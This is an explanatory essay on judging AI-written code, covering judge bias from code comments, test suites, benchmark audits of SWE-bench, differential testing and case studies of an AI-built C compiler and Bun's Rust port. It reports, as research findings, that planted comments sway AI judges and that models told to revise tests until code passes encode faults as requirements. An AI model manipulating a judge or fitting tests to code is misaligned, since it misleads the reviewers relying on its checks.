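|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 1.36 | −0.34 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 1.44 | −0.70 |
| The author is a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 1.38 | −0.14 |
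| A description of some other task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 1.20 | 0.33 |

A two-word comment that anyone could have typed made the model accept nearly half of the wrong solutions. The model could still tell correct code from wrong code about as well as before, but it was more willing to accept both. The remark about a beginner made it stricter, as a low opinion of the author might make a person. The false description was the most harmful, because it made the model reject many more correct solutions and left it somewhat less able to tell correct code from wrong code.

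A lower threshold for accepting code can sometimes reduce total errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stricter to begin with and accepted only 64.2% of the correct Python solutions. A comment containing the words "correct code" raised this to 82.8%. The model also accepted more wrong solutions, but its overall accuracy rose slightly, from about 72% to 74%. The comment helped by luck, because the model had been too strict. On code from an overconfident author, the same leniency would let more faults through.

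All of these models are old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. Still, a team that uses an AI judge should test it the same way, by giving it the same code with different comments and counting how often the verdict changes. Deleting the comments beforehand removes the most obvious cues, but not all of them. Random variable names alone raised the share of wrong Python solutions that GPT-4o accepted by about 8 percentage points. The surface cues still swayed the judges when Moon and colleagues told them to write test cases before scoring the code.

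## What can a test suite settle?

The words "correct code" in a comment made GPT-4o accept more wrong solutions, but no comment can change the result of an automated test. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with a result that somebody wrote down beforehand. A test suite for the median function might contain these three tests:

```python
assert median([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert median([5, 9, 7, 1, 3]) == 5
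assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5
```

The function passes the first two tests and fails the third, because it returns 3. The trusting reviewer could excuse a 3 on her own screen, but if the suite already requires 2.5, she has to change the test to excuse it, and her colleagues can see the change.

The computer compares the code's output with the required result, so nobody's expectations can affect the comparison. Expectations can still affect which inputs and required results people choose beforehand, and what they decide a pass or failure means afterward.

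### A sceptic and an enthusiast see the same pass

Suppose, using invented figures, that correct code passes a test suite 98% of the time and fails the rest because some tests contain mistakes or fail at random. Suppose wrong code passes a weak suite 20% of the time and a strong suite 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 4.9 (0.98 ÷ 0.20) for the weak suite and by 49 (0.98 ÷ 0.02) for the strong one.

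A sceptic gives the code a 0.3 chance of being correct before the tests run, and an enthusiast gives it 0.9.

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Code passes the weak suite | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Code passes the strong suite | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Code fails the weak suite | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Code fails the strong suite | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The two reviewers' estimates start 60 percentage points apart. A pass on the weak suite narrows the gap to 30 points, and a pass on the strong suite narrows it to 4. If a false accept is nine times as bad as a false reject, both reviewers should require the code to be at least 90% likely to be correct. The sceptic should then still reject the code after it passes the weak suite, but accept it after it passes the strong one.

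This assumes both reviewers know how strong the suite is. A sceptic who mistakes the weak suite for the strong one will be 95% sure the code is correct when only 68% is justified. The same mistake barely changes the enthusiast's confidence, but she will think about one such function in 440 is wrong when the true rate is one in 45.

The 20% is also an average over all kinds of wrong code. If somebody deletes the third test above, leaving only odd-length lists, the median function passes every time, even with a thousand more odd-length lists. The remaining tests give no evidence about even-length lists, because mishandling those doesn't affect whether a function passes.

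Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. The median function has no branches, so testing it on a list containing one number runs every line. A suite with only that test would have 100% coverage but could not expose the fault.

### How much wrong code gets through?

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, give figures that can be used to estimate the strength of some real test suites. They took 145 merged pull requests from the open-source Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They made small changes to the code, such as replacing one comparison with another, and ran the projects' own tests on more than 56,000 altered versions. Some changes did not affect what the code did, so for each version that passed, the researchers asked a language model to write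 a test that could tell it from the original.

Of the alterations that some test could detect, the projects' suites missed about 22% in SciPy, 26% in Qiskit and 79% in pandas. The SciPy and Qiskit rates are close to that of the weak suite in the example. The suites may be stronger elsewhere, because the researchers chose pull requests whose changed lines the existing tests did not fully cover, and in pandas they looked only at the part that reads and writes data. Small artificial changes may also be easier or harder to catch than language models' mistakes.

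In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had five models write solutions to programming tasks and compared the results with reference solutions. Most faults were easy to expose. About a third of the available tests made the typical faulty program return a different result from the reference solution.

The researchers then kept only the hardest fault for each task and model, and had a language model write tests with high coverage. On average, these suites included an input that made the program misbehave for 32% to 39% of the faults, but they detected only 1% to 2% because the tests usually specified the wrong expected results. Code with one of these faults would pass nearly as often as correct code, so passing would be almost no evidence that code is correct. Detection rates should be higher in everyday use, because these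 faults were unusually hard and half of the requests for code were deliberately vague or defective.

### Does it matter when somebody writes the tests?

Someone who writes a test before reading the code has to get the required result from the specification. Someone who has read the code can get it from the code instead. A reviewer who has worked out what the last line of the median function does with four numbers might write:

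```python
assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3
```

This looks like the test that was missing from the suite, but it turns the fault into a requirement.

Language models make this mistake often enough to measure. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions from five models and asked for tests in two ways. The model wrote tests either in the same conversation in which it had supposedly just written the faulty code, or in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25%.

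Showing a model both the code and the description raised fault detection by only about 2 percentage points over showing it the code alone. Coverage can't explain the difference, because the tests ran more than 95% of the lines under both arrangements. Konstantinou and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the quality of the results the tests require. An earlier study, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), gives an example of how these go wrong. A model dismissed an assertion because the model expected the method to return −2, a value it had taken from the code it was supposed to be checking.

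Even the better arrangement missed three quarters of the faults, which the researchers had again chosen to be difficult. If correct code passes 98% of the time, a pass would raise the sceptic's probability that the code is correct from 0.30 to only 0.33 with the tests written after the code, and to 0.36 with the better arrangement. Still, a team can easily get the improvement by asking for the tests in a new conversation that doesn't include the code.

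These experiments tested only models. A person who has read the code could plausibly make the same mistake, especially if they expect the code to be right, because they would then be inclined to take the required result from its output. People also tend to test inputs that should work, so a test suite written by a person can have the same gaps as the code.

A test suite is not necessarily stronger because a human wrote it. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that model-written tests detected real Python faults at four times the rate of human-written ones when the model received relevant context from the project. The human tests were general-purpose, which may have favored the model. But dismissing a test merely because an AI system wrote it is the same mistake as dismissing code for that reason. It is more useful to ask where the test's expected result came from.

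### Reading the tests before the code

A reviewer who didn't write the tests can still read them before seeing the code, which is different from learning that the code has passed them. The inputs and required results show what the test author thought the code should do, and the reviewer may notice a gap, such as every input list having odd length.

*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) reports the reading-order experiment mentioned earlier. It involved 92 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed one or two changes to a Java game in which the researchers had planted faults and maintainability problems, such as misleading names. The review tool showed some developers the tests first and others the production code (the code the tests check) first, and both groups could switch between the two. A third group saw only the production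 code.

| What the developer saw | Faults found in production code | Maintainability problems found in production code | Faults found in tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% | 7 min 11 s |
| Production code first | 33% | 21% | 17% | 6 min 27 s |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | – | 5 min 29 s |

Reading the tests first more than doubled the share of test faults that developers found. Developers who did this missed maintainability problems, but those problems don't make code incorrect. The experiment was too small to rule out that they also found modestly fewer faults in production code.

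A team that relies on its tests to settle arguments about AI-generated code should find this tradeoff attractive, because a faulty test can mislead everyone who later trusts the suite. However, the experiment doesn't show that reading tests first reduces bias.

Few reviewers work this way. Of 103 developers the researchers surveyed, 18% always or almost always started with the tests, while 40% almost never or never did. Some thought the production code mattered more, and others followed the order in which their tool listed the files. One preferred to read the production code first to "form my own opinion of what should be tested". That is a good reason to delay looking at the author's tests, but reviewers should form that opinion from the specification, because reading the code first may influence it.

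Automation may make reviewers less attentive to tests. Sun and colleagues (2026) replicated *When testing meets code review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) and found that reviewers discussed test improvements and possible defects less after projects adopted GitHub Actions, which can run tests automatically. A comparison over time can't show that GitHub Actions caused the decline.

### Is the code wrong, or the test?

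A reviewer can always blame a failure on the test. In the first table, the enthusiast still gives the code an 18% chance of being correct after it fails the weak suite, so she has some reason to suspect the test. Her reason is stronger the more often the suite fails correct code. If the suite failed correct code 30% of the time instead of 2%, she should still be about 77% sure that the code was correct.

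To find out which is wrong, she can look up the required result in the specification, ideally before she runs the test and learns which answer would suit her.

The harder problem is that people tend to inspect a test only after it fails. An enthusiast who does this will find the bad tests that the code fails but miss the bad tests that it passes, such as the test requiring 3. Even if every test she removes is bad, each removal makes the suite easier to pass.

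Tests that require faulty behaviour can stay in a test suite for a long time. Charoosaei and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for code they had planted faults in, without showing it the original code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, while 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test required that error.

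The procedure partly explains why so few tests exposed a fault. As in existing tools, the model was instructed to keep revising each test until the code passed, so a test exposed a fault only when the model failed to "repair" it. The figures therefore reflect this way of generating tests more than the model's ability to find faults.

Between 83% and 91% of the tests that required faulty behaviour still required it at the end of the project history the researchers followed. Such a test will fail if somebody corrects the code. A reviewer who distrusts whoever wrote the correction may take the failure as objective evidence against it, and reject correct code because of an old mistake in the suite.

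### What OpenAI found in two benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI programmers depend heavily on test suites, and many people base their expectations of a model on its scores. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used, contains 500 problems. For each problem, a model receives a description and the old code, and its change has to pass two sets of hidden tests. One set checks that the change solves the problem, and the other checks that it hasn't broken anything else.

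OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of the sample:

- in 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the solution that a correct change didn't need;
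- in 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description hadn't requested;
- in 5.1%, there was some other problem.

Tests lead to false rejects when they require something the task description doesn't mention. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so a model could solve the problem, give its function another name, and fail. In another, the original pull request had fixed three bugs and its tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

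The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because o3 often failed them. A test that fails correct code makes a problem hard to solve, so a sample chosen this way will contain many such tests. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, so the rate across all 500 is at least 16%, even if the 362 unaudited problems are all sound.

The sample also can't show how often wrong code passes. If a problem's tests were too lenient, o3 would probably have passed them consistently, and OpenAI would have left the problem out. The audit focused on failures, as the enthusiast does, so it was good at finding tests that were too strict but unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. This suited OpenAI, which wanted to learn whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limits or the benchmark's faults.

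This seems to conflict with METR's check of failing changes, which found a wrongly rejected fix on only one of 27 problems, but the two groups checked different things on different selections of problems. METR asked whether the tests had rejected a particular correct change, while OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct change. If a change is wrong, rejecting it is still the right result even when the test is too strict.

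OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first examined the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis.

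| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Reviewed in depth | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Judged faulty | 59.4% of those reviewed | 27.4% (agents and researcher) or 34.1% (engineers) of the whole set |
| Tests too lenient | Not reported | 4.1% or 9.4% of the whole set |

The second audit found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share that the agents and researcher found. Lenient tests are evidently harder to agree on, perhaps because a reviewer may have to imagine a wrong solution that nobody has submitted. Most of the faults, however, were kinds that could make tests reject correct code. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so they may contain more faults of either kind.

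OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best model had passed 80.3% of them all. If 70% of the tasks are sound, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed what the strict ones required, or learned about the solutions during training.

OpenAI found signs of such learning on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered nearly impossible. Its reasoning on one showed that it knew about a parameter from the project's release notes, which the tests required but the problem description didn't. Code that passes this way may be correct, but the pass is poor evidence that the model will do as well on a colleague's new problem. A reviewer who uses a benchmark score as a prior could therefore expect too much if the model had seen the answers, or too little if the tests had rejected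 correct solutions.

### What a pass allows a reviewer to claim

A passing test suite shows that the code gave the required results on the tested inputs, in the environment where the tests ran. Whether those results are right depends on the specification. To call the code correct, a reviewer also has to estimate how much wrong code would have passed the same tests, and an optimistic reviewer may underestimate this.

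Passing tests is even weaker evidence when the tests came with a pull request. OpenAI points out that people write such tests to check one particular change, not to set a standard for every possible solution. A change that passes may also not be ready to merge: METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the benchmark's grader.

If the median function passes the suite without the third test, the trusting reviewer can truthfully write "returns the right median for the odd-length lists we tried; even lengths untested". The distrustful reviewer could agree with that, and both would know to try an even-length list next.

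## What can a reference implementation settle?

A reviewer who wants to test the median function on thousands of lists needs to know the right result for each one. A reference implementation, which is a trusted program for the same task, can supply those results in under a second. The reviewer no longer picks inputs one at a time or works out each result by hand, so their expectations have fewer chances to influence the test. But someone still has to choose the reference, and it may be wrong.

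### The oracle problem

The test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling whether a program has behaved correctly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways to do this. Researchers have made much more progress on generating test inputs automatically than on checking the results.

The survey defines a perfect oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer, but nobody can know it except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so it makes no false accepts, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so it makes no false rejects. In general, no real oracle is both. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls oracles heuristics, useful aids that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

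Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge the results, and people often judge badly. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect statements a tool had inferred about Java programs. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study did about as badly with incorrect AI-written assertions.

Barr and colleagues call a second, independently written version of a program a pseudo-oracle. Davis and Weyuker proposed using one to test programs that people write because they don't already know the answer. Two programs that agree may both be wrong, so a pseudo-oracle is not ground truth.

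### Running the comparison

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company DIGITAL tested C compilers. They generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers and looked for differences in the results. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes how engineers at Google used the method to compare two versions of the same program.

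A reviewer could test the median function this way in six steps:

1. Define the valid inputs, here any list containing at least one number. Otherwise the programs may disagree about inputs that the specification doesn't cover, such as a list of words.
2. Generate inputs at random, for instance lists of one to ten whole numbers between 0 and 100.
3. Run both programs on every input.
4. Compare the results, allowing for a small difference that the reviewer has fixed beforehand.
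5. Shrink any input that causes a disagreement to the smallest one that still does.
6. Use the specification to decide which program is wrong.

This short program carries out steps 2 to 4, with Python's own median function as the reference:

```python
import random, statistics

for _ in range(3000):
    n = random.randint(1, 10)
    xs = [random.randint(0, 100) for _ in range(n)]
    if abs(median(xs) - statistics.median(xs)) > 1e-9:
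        print(xs)
```

It prints just under half of the lists, because about half have an even length and the two functions agree on the few of those whose middle values are equal. One of the printed lists might be [71, 8, 40, 93, 8, 62], for which the AI's function returns 62 and the reference returns 51. Removing one number makes the length odd, and the two functions then agree, so the reviewer has to remove two at a time. That shortens the list to [40, 62], and using smaller numbers gives [0, 1]. The AI's function returns 1 for this list and the reference returns 0.5, which is much easier to discuss than the original six numbers.

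DIGITAL's tools shrank test programs automatically by trying 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1. They typically reduced a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

The allowance in step 4 is necessary because two correct programs may round fractions differently. But with an allowance of 0.5, the function's wrong answer of 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] would pass. A trusting reviewer who chose the allowance after seeing the results could easily excuse the fault this way.

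A reviewer's expectations can also affect step 6. McKeeman reports that developers dismissed randomly generated failures with remarks such as "Nobody would do that" and "That error is not important". They had some reason to, since they already had more customer bug reports than they could handle. He also reports that most of the bugs the engineers found were in the compilers they used for comparison, so a reviewer can't assume that the program under test is the faulty one.

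### Choosing the reference means choosing the specification

Python's *statistics* module contains three functions that could serve as the reference:

| Reference | Result for [1, 2, 3, 4] | Verdict on the AI's result of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `statistics.median` | 2.5 | Incorrect |
| `statistics.median_high` | 3 | Correct |
| `statistics.median_low` | 2 | Incorrect |

All three functions work as documented. The AI's function returns the same result as `median_high` on every valid list, so a reviewer who chose that reference would never find a disagreement. The mistaken repair described earlier, which changed the position to `(len(s) - 1) // 2`, would match `median_low` on every valid list too.

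The comparison doesn't show which of the three the requester wanted. Here, they asked for the usual median, so `statistics.median` is the right reference. A trusting reviewer who sees the function fail against it and then switches to `median_high` has changed the specification to fit the code. To avoid this, it is safer to choose the reference and record it before running anything.

Specifications can also allow more than one correct answer. The C standard leaves some behaviour up to each compiler, so two compilers can give different results and both be right. Whenever a test program produced different results, DIGITAL's engineers reran it with added checks for operations that broke the standard's rules, and discarded it if a check failed.

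### How much does agreement prove?

Suppose that someone corrects the median function so that it averages the two middle values, and it then agrees with the reference on all 3,000 random lists. If the two programs really disagree on a share p of such lists, the chance of seeing no disagreement in N independent lists is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ N

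With 3,000 lists, the limit is about 0.1%. If the true disagreement rate were higher, a run with no disagreements would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit would be 3% with 100 lists and 0.0003% with a million.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way. If the program above had generated only odd-length lists, 3,000 agreements would have put no limit on disagreements about even-length ones. The inputs must also be independent, so 3,000 slight variations on one list don't count as 3,000 inputs.

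Random inputs can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, a test of 3,000 random inputs would miss it about 74% of the time. If the fault matters despite being rare, the reviewer should add inputs chosen to expose it.

Testing of this kind can't provide enough evidence for software that people's lives depend on. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish how reliable such software is. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in a billion, a tester would need about three billion successful runs, which would take 95 years at one run per second.

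### Mistakes that two programs share

The limit on disagreement between the new code and the reference also limits faults in the new code only if the reference is right wherever the new code is wrong. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested how often independently written programs fail together. Their 1986 experiment concerned N-version programming, in which several programs for the same task run side by side and the majority result is used.

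Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared their outputs with those of a "gold program", a separate version that had already been through several million tests.

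Individually, the programs were very reliable. Twenty-three of them were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on about 1%, within the 1.5% limit suggested by 200 successful tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. I calculate from the published failure rates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

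About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. One of these resembles the fault in the median function. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the points formed an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that the angle could also be 180. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor grasp of geometry, not to the specification.

Programs that fail on the same input can give different wrong answers. Each of these programs produced 241 results per input, any of which could be wrong, so comparing the outputs of two failing programs would still have exposed some faults. Knight and Leveson also limit their conclusion to the one small problem they studied. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accuse them of making inaccurate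 statements about it.

Shared mistakes limit what a reviewer can learn from any number of inputs. Suppose that wrong code has a 5% chance of sharing its mistake with the reference, and that correct code always agrees with it. Complete agreement then multiplies the odds that the code is correct by at most 20 (1 ÷ 0.05). The sceptic who starts at 0.3 can reach at most about 0.90, even if he runs a million inputs instead of 3,000. He would learn more from a second reference written by someone who approached the problem differently.

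He could also use a check that needs no reference. Barr and colleagues describe metamorphic relations, rules that connect a program's results on different inputs. For the usual median, changing the sign of every number in the list should change the sign of the result. The AI's function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] but −2 for [−1, −2, −3, −4], so it breaks the rule. Following the rule doesn't prove that a function is correct, since a function that always returned 0 would also follow it.

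### When the reference is wrong

HumanEval, a well-known early benchmark, shows that trusted references can contain mistakes. Researchers used its 164 small Python problems to compare language models. Each problem came with a human-written solution and about ten tests on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a method that generated hundreds more inputs per problem and used differential testing to compare the models' code with reference solutions.

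The added inputs exposed many faults. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the original tests on 145 of the problems but the extended tests on only 125. The models are now long out of date, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

Liu and colleagues also wrote their own reference solutions and compared them with the originals. They found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. In one solution that checked whether dates were valid, a missing pair of brackets caused it to reject the 31st of every month, and none of the benchmark's own tests revealed this.

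A correct date checker written by an AI system would have given a different result from that solution on 31 December 1999. A reviewer who assumed the human-written reference was right would then have rejected correct code.

The reviewer's expectation can still be useful evidence. Excluding the slow ones, about 9% of the original references gave wrong results, compared with 24% of GPT-4's solutions. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, a disagreement would come from an error in the AI's code about three times as often as from an error in the reference. The reviewer could sensibly check the AI's code first, but would need the specification to decide the particular case.

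Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with producing many versions of a program, now that language models have made this easy. A second model could write the reference, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Liu and colleagues built a set of about 14 tests per problem from inputs that had exposed other models' wrong solutions. It caught 16 of the 20 faulty GPT-4 solutions that the original tests had missed, whereas a set of about 11 tests chosen for coverage caught only four. This suggests that the models often failed on the same inputs, although those inputs may have been hard for any programmer.

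### An AI-written compiler and GCC

A dispute in February 2026 shows which disagreements a reference implementation can settle. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

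The agents made good progress while they had hundreds of separate tests to work on. But compiling the kernel was a single huge task, so all 16 met the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as the reference. The procedure was:

1. Compile a randomly chosen majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler.
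2. Combine them and see whether the kernel works.
3. If it works, the fault isn't in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
4. If it fails, recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down where the fault is.

If one file out of 1,000 caused the failure, someone could find it in about ten rounds by compiling half of the remaining candidates with GCC each time. Some failures appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, so Carlini also had to search for such pairs.

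This procedure compares whole kernels, not the results of individual functions. A kernel can start successfully even if the compiler has mistranslated a part that hasn't run yet. Carlini also reports a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites, including GCC's own, and says the compiler can build several other large programs but not every project he tried.

The comparison gave good evidence that the compiler worked on a large and difficult program. It couldn't settle several other questions that people were asking:

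| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Can it build a working Linux kernel? | Building the kernel and running it |
| Does it work without GCC? | Checking which other tools it uses |
| Did Claude write it without copying earlier compilers? | The model's training data and the compiler's source code |
| Is it well designed? | Expert review of the code |
| How much credit does the AI deserve? | A record of what the person and the agents each did |

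Carlini himself says the compiler depends on GCC in places. On one type of processor, Linux needs 16-bit code of at most 32 kilobytes to start. Claude's compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it hands that part to GCC. The demonstration video also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. People who accept these facts can still disagree about whether to call it a complete compiler.

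Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation" because Claude had no internet access while writing the compiler. Critics objected that it drew on earlier compilers. In a review that Modular published, the compiler expert Chris Lattner calls that criticism ridiculous, since he learned from GCC himself when building the Clang compiler. Showing that Claude's compiler matches GCC's behaviour can't settle this dispute, which is about what counts as original work.

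Opinions about quality differed less. Lattner compares the compiler to a "competent textbook implementation" that a strong team of undergraduates might build. Carlini says the compiler's Rust code is reasonable but far from what an expert would write, and that the programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with optimizations turned off.

Credit is harder to settle. The press report *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* calls the result a real advance but describes the human support behind it as "babysitting". Carlini says he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and that the check on their work had to be nearly perfect or they would solve the wrong problem. Someone who expected little of AI could therefore accept that the compiler built Linux and still give most of the credit to Carlini and GCC.

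GCC also suited this task unusually well as a reference, because Carlini had asked for a compiler compatible with it, so its behaviour was part of the specification. A team building something new often has no existing program whose behaviour it wants to match.

### Bun's move to Rust

An old program is also a natural reference for a translation that replaces it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original was about 535,000 lines long. Sumner created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic.

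AI reviewers compared the first translated files with the originals, and the team ran Bun's existing test suite of about a million assertions on the new version. But Sumner wanted the translation partly because memory faults in the old version caused crashes. A perfect match would have preserved those crashes, so the old version was a good reference only for the behaviour he wanted to keep.

The blog post *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026), written about a week after the team merged the Rust translation, calls it "AI slop" and says that people have lost most of their trust in Bun, but concedes that it was probably too early to say whether the decision was objectively good. Sumner later wrote that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had used the Rust version since June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing evidence that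 it contained the Rust version. This confirms that people were using the translation, but a lack of complaints is weaker evidence of correctness than a comparison with the reference implementation, because users often don't know what result a program should have given.
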